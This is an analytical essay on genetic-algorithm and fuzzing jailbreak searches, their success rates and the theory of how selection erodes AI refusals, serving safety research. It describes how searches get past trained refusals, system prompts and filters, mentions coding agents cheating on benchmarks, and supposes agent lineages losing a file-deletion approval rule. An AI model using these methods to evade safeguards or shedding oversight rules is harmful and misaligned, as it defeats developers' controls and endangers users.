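# Genetic-algorithm jailbreak search as evidence that selection erodes AI safeguards

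## What is being selected, and what guards it

Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, and they decline some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also found them with evolutionary algorithms, which don't require an understanding of why a prompt works. These programs keep a collection of prompts, alter them, test them on a model, and repeat the process with the ones that come closest to working.

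The same loop can run on AI systems. An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and standing instructions that let it carry out tasks over many steps. Developers copy agents, change the copies and keep the versions that do well. Some experimental systems, called self-evolving agents, rewrite their own memory, prompts or code based on their results. If a simple search that keeps whatever works can get past a model's refusals, what happens to safeguards when the agents themselves are copied, changed and selected?

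### How a model comes to refuse

After its initial training on vast amounts of text, a model has knowledge but no settled habit of declining requests, so developers add that habit afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the field, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the principal method. Human annotators rate a model's outputs, and further training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. If annotators prefer a refusal to a helpful answer when the request is dangerous, the model learns to refuse such requests more often. In adversarial training, developers also create their own jailbreaks and train the model to handle them. The result is a trained refusal, a tendency to decline harmful requests that is stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its responses.

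Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so developers patch the attacks they know about while attackers look for others. *Jailbroken* (2023) offered two reasons why undiscovered attacks always remain. The first is that training pursues several objectives, and a prompt can make following instructions conflict with staying safe. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that a model's general abilities cover a much wider range of inputs than its safety training does, so the model can understand some requests that are unlike anything it learned to decline. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the second idea and adds the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

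Interpretability research suggests that trained refusal varies considerably between models. In transplantation experiments on two model families, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traced refusal mostly to the MLP layers, and repeatedly to layers 8 to 11. This concentration would help explain why small, targeted changes to the weights can undo refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. Two models that refuse equally often may therefore differ in how easily their refusal breaks.

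### Text, weights and filters

A safeguard can be in the model's weights (as trained refusal is), in text the model reads, or in a program outside the model.

Written safeguards are usually placed in the system prompt. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes this as a set of natural-language instructions, often placed before the user's input, that tell the model what its application is for. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe these instructions as layered. The model's provider sets baseline rules, the developer of an application adds more, and users may add preferences, which rank lowest. Much of the system prompt's appeal is that providers can revise it quickly without retraining the model. In coding agents, the standing instructions are often kept in ordinary configuration files, which anyone with write access, including the agent, can shorten.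 *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a model complies less when one such file contradicts another.

A written safeguard depends on the model being trained to follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that models give system prompts priority over user requests because developers trained them to. This training can fail when a model gives too much internal weight to the user's request and lets it override the system prompt's rule. Neumann and colleagues conclude that regulators can control a prompt's text without necessarily controlling the model's behaviour.

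Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured what the text does contribute. They gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts of eight kinds and three degrees of clarity, and analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, a method for separating skill from readiness to respond. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. Then

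d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means the model refuses requests of either kind more readily. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.56, and so does a model that refuses 97% and 25%. The second model blocks more unsafe requests only because its c is lower.

System prompts mostly changed c, the models' readiness to refuse. The choice of model accounted for most of the variation in d′ (a partial η² of 0.91, where 1 would be all of the variation left after setting the other factors aside), while the kind of system prompt accounted for little (0.08). The kind of prompt had a larger effect on c (0.29), and all 13 models were readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. These results rest mainly on ten open-weight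 models, since the three frontier models faced only 28 to 30 requests each. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a consistent finding about a prompt that primed the model to refuse. The prompt blocked nothing itself, but the model under it refused 39 of 100 benign requests, compared with 8 when there was no defence.

Written rules can still largely determine conduct that training has left open. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on a coding benchmark in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to 1% in the best case. An agent that lost those instructions would presumably go back to cheating.

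An external filter is a separate classifier or program that blocks inputs, outputs or actions. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, distinguishes refusals written by the model from cases where the surrounding system returns an error or nothing at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computation and have weaknesses under attack. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence-in-depth in the November 2025 update to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

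A change of prompt can remove or bypass both written safeguards and trained refusals, and in that respect both are prompt-level safeguards. The literature does not use the phrase consistently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "prompt-level defense" to mean one that leaves the model itself unmodified, which includes input filters but not trained refusal.

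### Selection among prompts

Selection means keeping and copying some variants more than others because of how they score or fare. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of when selection produces evolution, and he later revised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents both versions. The revised version requires that individuals vary, that the variation is heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

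A population of prompts in a jailbreak search meets all three. The prompts differ in wording. The program makes new prompts by editing or combining old ones, so each resembles its parents more than it resembles the rest of the pool. The program decides which variants to keep using a fitness score, which can be a number or a comparison, so some prompts have many descendants and others have none. The score comes from trying the prompt on the target model, and the query budget limits how many trials the search can make.

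Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives reasons to count jailbreak search as evolution in the proper sense, even though a programmer chooses the score and a second language model often writes the variants. He treats the line between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant, and he allows variation that already leans in a useful direction. He adds that in such cases selection may explain less of the outcome. When a capable language model writes the jailbreak variants, a prompt's success is partly due to that model, and the attack success rate alone cannot separate the model's contribution from that of selection.

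Godfrey-Smith also considers a population in which some individuals die and none reproduce. He regards such culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not enough by itself. The counterpart in jailbreaking is to try many unrelated prompts and keep whichever works. This can be effective. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time at prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in a model's input. A result can be credited to selection only if the search does better than the same number of tries without inheritance.

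This literature uses three families of search. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, and fills the next generation with offspring of the better ones. Recombination splices parts of two parents together, and mutation makes small changes to the result. Many versions also carry the best candidate over unchanged so that it isn't lost by chance. Because the method needs only a score, it is useful when nobody can calculate which changes would improve a candidate. AutoDAN, from 2023, is the best-known jailbreak search of this kind.

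Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer alters an input from a stock of known inputs, runs the program on it and checks for a crash or other new behaviour. Inputs that produce something new join the stock to be altered further. Fuzzing doesn't require generations or recombination, but the inputs that join the stock are still parents of later ones. GPTFuzzer applies this method to language models, with an initial stock of existing prompts written by people, and treats a model's compliance as the failure to find.

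A quality-diversity search, of which Rainbow Teaming is the main example, builds a collection of prompts. Its designer divides the possible prompts into kinds, for example by the type of harm a prompt asks about and the style in which it asks, and the search keeps the best prompt it has found for each kind. A new prompt competes only with the current best of its own kind, so a mediocre prompt of a rare kind survives where a genetic algorithm would have dropped it. The collection shows how widely a model's gaps are spread, which a single winning prompt cannot show.

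### Two meanings of erosion

A jailbreak search leaves the target's weights and system prompt unchanged, so the safeguard stays fixed while the prompts evolve towards inputs it never covered. "Erosion" is therefore a loose word for this. The search exposes existing gaps, which reduces what anyone can claim for the safeguard, but a plain harmful request still gets the same refusal as before. The harm comes from the prompts the search finds, which other people can copy. Developers can also use them as examples for adversarial training.

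An agent lineage is a line of agents in which each version inherits text, memory or code from an earlier one, with changes. The inherited text can include a written safeguard, which selection can remove. Suppose that 100 agents differ only in whether their instructions require human approval before they delete files, and that 50 have the rule. Waiting for approval slows those 50 down. The operator looks only at finished tasks, and so makes one copy of each agent that has the rule and three of each agent that lacks it, then retires the originals. The share with the rule falls from 50% to 25% after one round, to 10% after two and to under 4% after three. Almost all the agents can now delete files without approval in response to an ordinary request, even though nobody has attacked them or written a jailbreak prompt.

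The numbers are invented, and the example's result depends on the assumption that agents carrying the rule are copied less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a condition from the philosopher Samir Okasha that a population responds to selection on a trait only if the number of offspring that parents leave covaries with the character of those offspring. A safeguard can therefore erode in this way only if the agents copied most tend to produce copies that lack it. If the operator instead discards agents that delete the wrong files, the covariance changes sign and selection preserves the rule. If the rule doesn't affect the score, it may still disappear, but through drift (chance or copying errors) rather than selection.

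A safeguard's exposure to this second kind of erosion depends on where it sits. Text in a system prompt or memory file is exposed if the process that makes new versions of the agent can edit it. A trained refusal is exposed once versions train their own weights instead of all running on the same ones. NIST lists fine-tuning (further training) that removes refusal behaviour among the things an attacker with control of a model can do. An external filter is exposed only if new versions inherit the code that calls it and can rewrite that code.

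The two kinds can also occur together. A lineage whose weights never change might accumulate instructions or memories that happen to work like a jailbreak, bypassing the trained refusal without removing it. An experimenter who finds that an evolved agent refuses less than its ancestor therefore has to determine whether the agent's text has lost a rule, its weights have changed, or new text is bypassing a refusal that is still there.

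## What theory predicts about search against refusals

### Sampling without selection

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 999 times and an answer once. Suppose that every try has the same chance p of producing a jailbreak and that no try affects another. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

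If each prompt independently has a probability p = 0.001 of getting past a refusal, an attacker who tries n = 500 prompts has about a 39% chance of at least one success. With 5,000 prompts, the chance is more than 99%. The attacker only has to keep trying, since no prompt is derived from an earlier one. This is the baseline for judging an evolutionary search.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how often repeated attempts could jailbreak the leading models of the time. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and sent each model up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each one, stopping when a version worked. The attack success rate is the share of requests that produced at least one jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.6% when each request was sent once, unaltered, 41% with up to 100 altered versions and 78%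 with up to 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with up to 10,000. They checked the flagged answers by hand, but counted incomplete answers as successes if the information was relevant. They also switched off an optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models.

The random alterations accounted for much of the success. Across 500 tries, altered text requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on the three models compared. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, repeating an unaltered request barely helped.

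Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of tries N roughly as a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^−b

Here ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. If b were 0.3, ten times as many tries would halve the left-hand side. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but it underestimated the models that ended with high success rates.

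This is much slower growth than the independent-trials formula gives for a single p, probably because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have p = 0.01 and the other half p = 0.00001. After 500 tries, nearly all of the first half have succeeded and almost none of the second, so the total is about 50%. Putting the average p into the formula would give 92%. As the easy requests run out, further growth depends increasingly on the hard ones.

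Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived the power law from this idea. They assumed that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. For large N the average then becomes

ASR ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^−α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The exponent α depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a method that plugged each request's observed success rate into the simple formula. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model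 on the first try and had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) later disputed the shape of the curve. It showed that a power law appears when some requests are almost perfectly safe. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a jailbreak per try, the share of requests not yet jailbroken falls exponentially, which is much faster. With a small Llama model and a prompt from a gradient-based search, the safest requests still produced a jailbreak on roughly one try in ten. At that rate, at most 0.5% of requests would be refused on all 50 of 50 tries. So a search that finds one good prompt can make simple repetition much more effective afterwards.

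Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. He also argues that the exponential stretch may come from using a small set of requests. Once the budget is large enough to break the hardest request in the set, that request largely determines the rest of the curve, and a single request with a single p always gives an exponential. His five-parameter model, fitted on up to 100 altered versions per request, predicted the results at 10,000 more accurately than the method of Feng and colleagues on both language models where he compared them. The evidence is narrow, though, because he used open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the prompt rather than to its text. A human audit of one of these models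 also found that only 14% of the answers his main automated judge had flagged were actually harmful.

I expect the disagreement to matter most to anyone extrapolating from a few hundred tries to a few million. It matters less for a comparison with evolutionary search, because all of these models assume each try is independent of earlier ones. Biroli explicitly excludes iterative attacks such as AutoDAN.

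### What keeping partial successes adds

Suppose a jailbreak needs five particular changes to a prompt, and a random try has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any given one. All five appear together in about one of every 100^5, or 10^10, random tries. A search that keeps each useful change it finds needs about 100 tries for each change, or about 500 in all. An attacker making 500 random tries without keeping any changes would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of finding all five together.

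Selection reduces the number of tries only if the score goes up with each change. If the score records only whether the model refused, and the model refuses until all five changes are present, a prompt with four of them scores the same as a prompt with none, so selection does not favor it. The expected number of tries then goes back to something like 10^10, regardless of the population size or the method of recombination.

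Partial plateaus also slow the search. If the score first moves when three changes are present, finding those three together takes about a million tries and finding the other two takes only about 200 more, so the longest flat stretch accounts for nearly all the tries. A score can also mislead. For example, if the first necessary change makes a refusal more likely by itself, a search that keeps only the best-scoring prompt would discard the one it needed. Keeping a varied population helps with this.

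An experiment by Hughes and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a retained component can help. They put a known jailbreak prefix in front of each request and then applied their random alterations as before. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, but adding it to the random alterations cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. The researchers chose the prefix themselves, so the experiment doesn't test selection, but it does show that a component with little effect by itself can save thousands of tries when combined with further variation.

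Experiments are needed to find out how often real refusals give a search any signal about which failed prompts came closer to working. A developer who wants to resist search has a reason to remove that signal, so that a prompt that nearly works scores the same as one that is far from working. Such uniform scores are one possible explanation for why AutoDAN stalled against a strong system prompt.

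### Price's equation

Price's equation generalizes the accounting in the five-change example, which uses convenient numbers. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts, which *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes as the change due to parents having different numbers of offspring and the change due to offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the equation to language and notes that it covers any mode of transmission, including learning and culture. It therefore also applies to copied prompts.

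Let z be the trait of a parent, such as the number of useful changes in a prompt. Let w be its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the average number, and let Δz be the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the new average is E[w(z + Δz)], where E means the average over parents. The old average was E[z]. Since w averages 1 by definition, E[wz] − E[z] is the covariance of w and z, and subtracting the old average from the new one gives

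Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

A trait's average changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change that copying introduces, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

For example, a search might start with 100 prompts, of which 20 contain a useful change (z = 1) and 80 don't (z = 0). It makes three copies of each of the 20 and, on average, half a copy of each of the others, for a total of 100. The covariance between w and z is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and with perfect copying the share of prompts containing the change rises from 20% to 60%. If one in ten copies of the prompts with the change loses it, the second term is −0.06 and the share reaches 54%. If two in three lose it, the second term is −0.4 and the share stays at 20%, even though the search copied prompts with the change more often. If all prompts score the same, each is copied once on average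 (w = 1) and the covariance is zero, apart from chance.

A limit on selection follows. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the search copies all prompts about equally, or if the prompts hardly differ in the trait, selection can't move the average far. Next, suppose that offspring keep only a fraction h of the amount by which their parent differed from the average, and that copying has no other bias. Then E[w Δz] = −(1 − h) Cov(w, z), and the equation reduces to

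Δz̄ = h Cov(w, z)

Selection therefore changes a population only to the extent that members' scores affect how many copies they leave and the copies inherit the differences between members. In the invented example of agents selected for finishing tasks, the covariance between having the approval rule and being copied was −0.25, so the same equation gives the fall from 50% to 25% in the share of agents with the rule.

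Luck in the scoring has a similar effect to poor inheritance. *The Price Equation Program* separates variation in fitness due to an inherited trait from variation due to circumstances, and only the first carries over to the next generation. Variation due to circumstances can be large for jailbreak prompts. When Hughes and colleagues reran text prompts that had already worked once, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search that scores each prompt on one response will therefore carry some prompts into the next generation that succeeded only by luck. Rerunning prompts can show which are reliable, but it uses up the query budget.

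Results can change greatly depending on whether a jailbreak must succeed once or repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure under which a request counts as jailbroken only if every attempt succeeds. A prompt that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure matters to an attacker who needs one answer, while the second is closer to what matters for a prompt that others will copy and reuse.

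The Price equation only splits a change in the average into a selection term and a transmission term, so it can't predict whether a particular search will work. It can separate the effect of selection from the effect of a language model that writes the variants. If the model tends to improve the variants, that improvement appears in the transmission term, and the average could rise even if the program picked parents at random. *Price's equation made clear* emphasises that the equation doesn't imply in advance which term is larger.

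### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Everything so far assumes that a working prompt exists. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which one must. In the paper's summary, if training makes a behaviour rarer but leaves its probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length.

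They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, and they measure a model by the expected score of its next sentence. They then write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved one before any prompt. (This α and the β below have nothing to do with the beta distribution above.) Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the balance, because text that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊ is evidence that the ill-behaved source is the one writing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of P₋ are

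[α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

The theorem has three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The expected score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ whatever the prompt, so that no prompt can make this component behave well. And the two components must remain distinguishable: on text drawn from P₋, the expected gap between their predictions for the next sentence, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, must stay above some β > 0 however long the text gets. Each added sentence then multiplies the odds by a factor of about e^β or more, and enough sentences will overcome any starting weight. For any ε > 0, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

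(1/β)[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

This result is discouraging for developers because the prompt length given by the formula grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With the values least favourable to the attacker and ε = 0.1, α is about one in ten trillion and the formula gives seven sentences. Making α a million times smaller would add about three more.

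A second theorem covers models given a preset prompt, such as a system prompt, that encourages good behaviour. Under some further assumptions about the two components, a misaligning prompt still exists, but the length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the length of the preset prompt. A third theorem covers conversations. The model's refusals become part of the text it reads and pull it back towards P₊, so the user has to write more to misalign it.

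The theorem requires more than a harmful behaviour with a probability above zero. It also assumes that the model contains an ill-behaved component whose influence a prompt can increase. A model that ignored its prompt and produced a harmful sentence once in a million times would not meet this assumption, because nothing the user typed could make that sentence more likely. Real chatbots do respond to prompts, and Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that models pick up personas from the text they read. But it is still an assumption that a model that refuses a given request contains a component that behaves badly under every prompt.

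Their experiments support the mechanism more than the general claim. They could not extract a true P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and used the copy's text to prompt the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values predicted, and a preset prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours tested, "agreeableness" and anti-immigration views, are not much like the refusal to give dangerous instructions, which developers train for much more heavily.

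### From existence to a working attack

Proving that a working prompt exists doesn't give an attacker a way to find it, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible prompts of 20 words. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts by sampling from P₋. They acknowledge that nobody has access to P₋ in real applications, but reply that a fine-tuned substitute worked in practice. That is a good reply for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, but a weaker one for a model behind an interface, where the attacker may see only the responses and faces the same difficulties as in the five-change example. If the score is flat, the search fails even though the theorem is true.

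Attackers also have finite budgets. At p = 10^−9, an attacker with 10,000 tries has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, and a provider can limit tries or close accounts long before that. Even in Biroli's experiments on fairly small models, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a jailbreak under the stricter criteria. But a limit on tries helps only against requests that are already hard to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 100 tries per request against GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. Limits on prompt length look even less promising, because the prompt lengths estimated from the theorem are only a few sentences.

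The theorem doesn't cover external filters, because it describes the text a model produces and not what a separate program lets through. The nearest case that Wolf and colleagues analyse is a system that generates n replies and shows the user the best-behaved one. This adds only (log n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length, or about one sentence for 100 replies at β = 5. But that system always shows a reply, whereas a filter can reject all of them, so the proof doesn't extend to filters.

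The independent-trials formula still applies to a filtered system, with p as the chance of getting past every layer. Suppose a model complies on 1% of tries and a filter misses 1% of harmful answers, independently of each other, so the combined chance per try is 0.01%. Over 500 tries, the filter cuts the attacker's chance of success from 99% to 5%, but over 10,000 tries the chance rises to 63%. Independence is a strong assumption, since the wording that gets past the model may also disguise the answer from the filter or make it easier to spot. A filter also affects the feedback available to a search. If the system returns the same error for every blocked attempt, a prompt that got past the model and failed only at the filter scores no better than one that failed at the start.

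## Experiments on fixed models: AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both date from 2023, and developers have since replaced the models they attacked. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, already targeted Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The success rates below therefore don't show how well current models resist these attacks. The experiments are still useful because they measure selection under controlled conditions. The target's weights stayed fixed, the researchers chose the starting prompts and query budget, and they could disable parts of the search to measure what each contributed.

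The most informative target in both papers is Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open-weight model that Meta had trained heavily to refuse. The other open-weight targets were much easier to jailbreak, often with human-written prompts.

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, had already tried a simpler genetic algorithm. It started from random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and used neither human-written jailbreaks nor a language model to write variants. It was also black-box, meaning it used only the model's replies, and it scored each string by how closely those replies resembled a compliant opening. With 50,000 to 150,000 queries per search, the best strings succeeded on more than 90% of held-out requests against Vicuna-7b, another small open-weight model, and more than 95% against Llama-2-7b-chat.

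Those rates are hard to compare with results from other studies. Lapid and colleagues told the models to open with one phrase if they knew the answer and another if they didn't. They counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained the first phrase and no refusal phrase. With this setup, Llama-2-7b-chat complied with 16.3% of requests before any attack, and Vicuna with 0.6%. In the AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer experiments, however, Llama 2 was much harder to jailbreak than Vicuna.

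### AutoDAN: a separate search for each request

In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate search for each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. They created the starting population by having GPT-4 rewrite one well-known jailbreak, which users had written by hand, into many variants.

To score a variant, the program joins it to the request and calculates the probability that the target model assigns to a compliant opening. Two prompts that are both refused can therefore get different scores, which gives the search the partial credit that the five-change example depended on. But the program needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so it can't directly target most commercial chatbots.

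The rounds then run as in any genetic algorithm, and the best prompts carry over unchanged. Parent prompts swap sentences, and GPT-4 occasionally rewords the result. Liu and colleagues found that the score stopped improving in this plain version, so they added a finer level of search over individual words. They call the combination a hierarchical genetic algorithm. A search ends when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after 100 rounds.

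On Llama-2-7b-chat without a system prompt, the original hand-written jailbreak succeeded on 2.3% of requests and the evolved prompts on 60.8%. On Vicuna-7b, the rate rose from 34% to 98%. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. This test is crude, but GPT-4 as a second judge gave similar figures for Llama-2 (3.5% and 65.6%).

Evolution explains only part of the jump from 2.3% to 60.8%, because the hand-written prompt was tried once per request, while each search could test whole populations for up to 100 rounds. GCG, a search that uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to change, is a fairer comparison because it also made many attempts at each request. It reached 45.4% and took about 15 minutes per request on one GPU, compared with about 12 for AutoDAN. At AutoDAN's speed, a single GPU would take more than four days to run all 520 requests.

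AutoDAN's prompts also read as ordinary English, which GCG's do not. When Liu and colleagues added a filter that rejects improbable text, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell to zero while AutoDAN's didn't change. That advantage depends on the filter's threshold. *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024) repeated the test with its own threshold, and AutoDAN's rate on the same model fell from 46% to zero. Results also differed for paraphrasing, a defence that rewords the prompt before the model answers. Liu and colleagues used a second model to reword the prompts, and AutoDAN still succeeded on 68 of 100 requests against Vicuna-7b. In *When LLM Meets DRL*, where the target model reworded the prompts itself, the rate was 8%.

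The main result also depends on leaving out the system prompt. Liu and colleagues admit that the search did poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt. They liken this to vanishing gradients, a problem in neural-network training where the signal for improvement fades to almost nothing. They give no figures and didn't test whether flat scores were the cause.

### GPTFuzzer: templates that work on many questions

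Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, evolved templates, which are jailbreak texts with a gap for any harmful question. They began with 77 templates people had shared online and tried each with 100 questions on three models. On ChatGPT and Vicuna-7b, the best template worked for 99 of the 100 questions. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the best template worked for only 20 questions, and 47 of the 77 templates worked for none. No template worked for 46 of the questions on that model.

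GPTFuzzer picks a template from its stock, and ChatGPT rephrases it, lengthens it, shortens it, merges it with a second template, or writes a new one in the same style. The program then inserts a question into the result and sends it to the target model, and a trained classifier judges the reply. Only templates that work join the stock. The search needs only the model's replies, so it can run against a commercial chatbot, but its score for a single question is only pass or fail.

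Yu and colleagues first attacked the 46 resistant questions one at a time, with up to 500 queries for each. They then searched for templates that work on many questions, with 50,000 queries in total. The second search tried each new template on all 100 questions, so it could test about 500 templates, and it kept any that worked at least once. They ran both searches from four different sets of starting templates.

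| Starting templates | Resistant questions jailbroken (of 46) | Average queries per question | Best evolved template (share of 100 questions) | Best five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |
| Hand-written templates, no search | 0 | n/a | 20% | 47% |

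In the most striking result, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 questions with about 22 queries each, but its templates did not evolve over generations. A single-question search stops at its first success and discards every failure, so no altered template became a parent, and every template that worked was a direct child of one of the five originals. Selection happened beforehand, when Yu and colleagues ranked the 77 templates by how well they had worked on the other questions.

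That ranking itself took 7,700 queries, and the 46 searches took about 1,000 more. Searching from all 77 templates, with no ranking, took about 8,200 queries, or 9,100 if the published average leaves out the three failures. Ranking the templates first therefore saved few or no queries for these 46 questions. It would help an attacker with many more questions, who could keep using the same five templates.

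Templates that had never worked on any question still led to success on 21 of the 46. Selection can't explain this, because it had no earlier success to act on. The successes came from ChatGPT's rewriting, whatever the failed templates already contained, and having 500 tries. Yu and colleagues suggest that these templates still held the basics of a jailbreak, or that Meta had trained the model against them specifically, in which case a modest rewrite could be enough to get around the training.

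The search for general templates did run over generations, and its starting templates mattered much less. Starting from only the 47 failed templates, it produced one that worked on 53 of the 100 questions, compared with 60 when it started from the full set. The same restriction had halved the number of successes in the single-question searches. The general search had a much larger budget, scored templates by the share of 100 questions they worked on rather than as pass or fail, and could build on its own successes. Yu and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT, starting from the only three hand-written templates that had failed completely, and it produced a template that worked on every question. On Vicuna-7b only one template had failed completely, and the best template derived from it worked on about 40% of the questions.

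The percentages for evolved templates are somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues chose the best of several hundred templates using the same 100 questions on which they report results. They also don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so I wouldn't draw any conclusions from the order of the 47%, 53% and 57%. The work also required more than queries to the target, and the project as a whole used more than 300 million ChatGPT tokens.

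### Transfer to other requests and other models

Both papers also tested whether evolved prompts work beyond the requests and models they evolved on. Liu and colleagues tried the prompt evolved for each request on the next 20 requests in the set. On Llama-2-7b-chat, these prompts worked 28% of the time, about half the rate for prompts evolved on the request itself but twelve times the rate for the original hand-written prompt.

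Transfer between models was uneven. Prompts evolved on Llama-2-7b-chat worked on 73% of requests against both Vicuna-7b and Guanaco-7b, a third open-weight model, but prompts evolved on either of those worked on only 6% of requests against Llama 2. This is probably because easy targets select weakly. If nearly any sensible variant works, the surviving prompts needn't have the features required to overcome stronger refusals.

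The results on commercial models were just as uneven. The prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked for 66% of requests to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but for fewer than 1% of requests to GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 figure was also soon out of date. Yu and colleagues found that between that version and the June 2023 update, the average number of hand-written templates that worked on a question fell from 52 to 22. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points.

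GPTFuzzer's transfer results look much better than AutoDAN's, probably in part because Yu and colleagues selected templates that worked on several models. Their search used 80,000 queries, tried every new template on three models, and kept only those that worked on all three. They then tested the best five on 100 new questions. At least one of the five worked for 90% or more of the questions on Claude 2 and PaLM 2, about 80% on Llama-2-70b-chat, and more than 60% on GPT-4 and Google's Bard. But these rates are based on five tries per question, whereas AutoDAN's rate for GPT-4 is based on one, and the questions and judges also differ. Hand-written templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, so some of the ability to transfer existed before the search.

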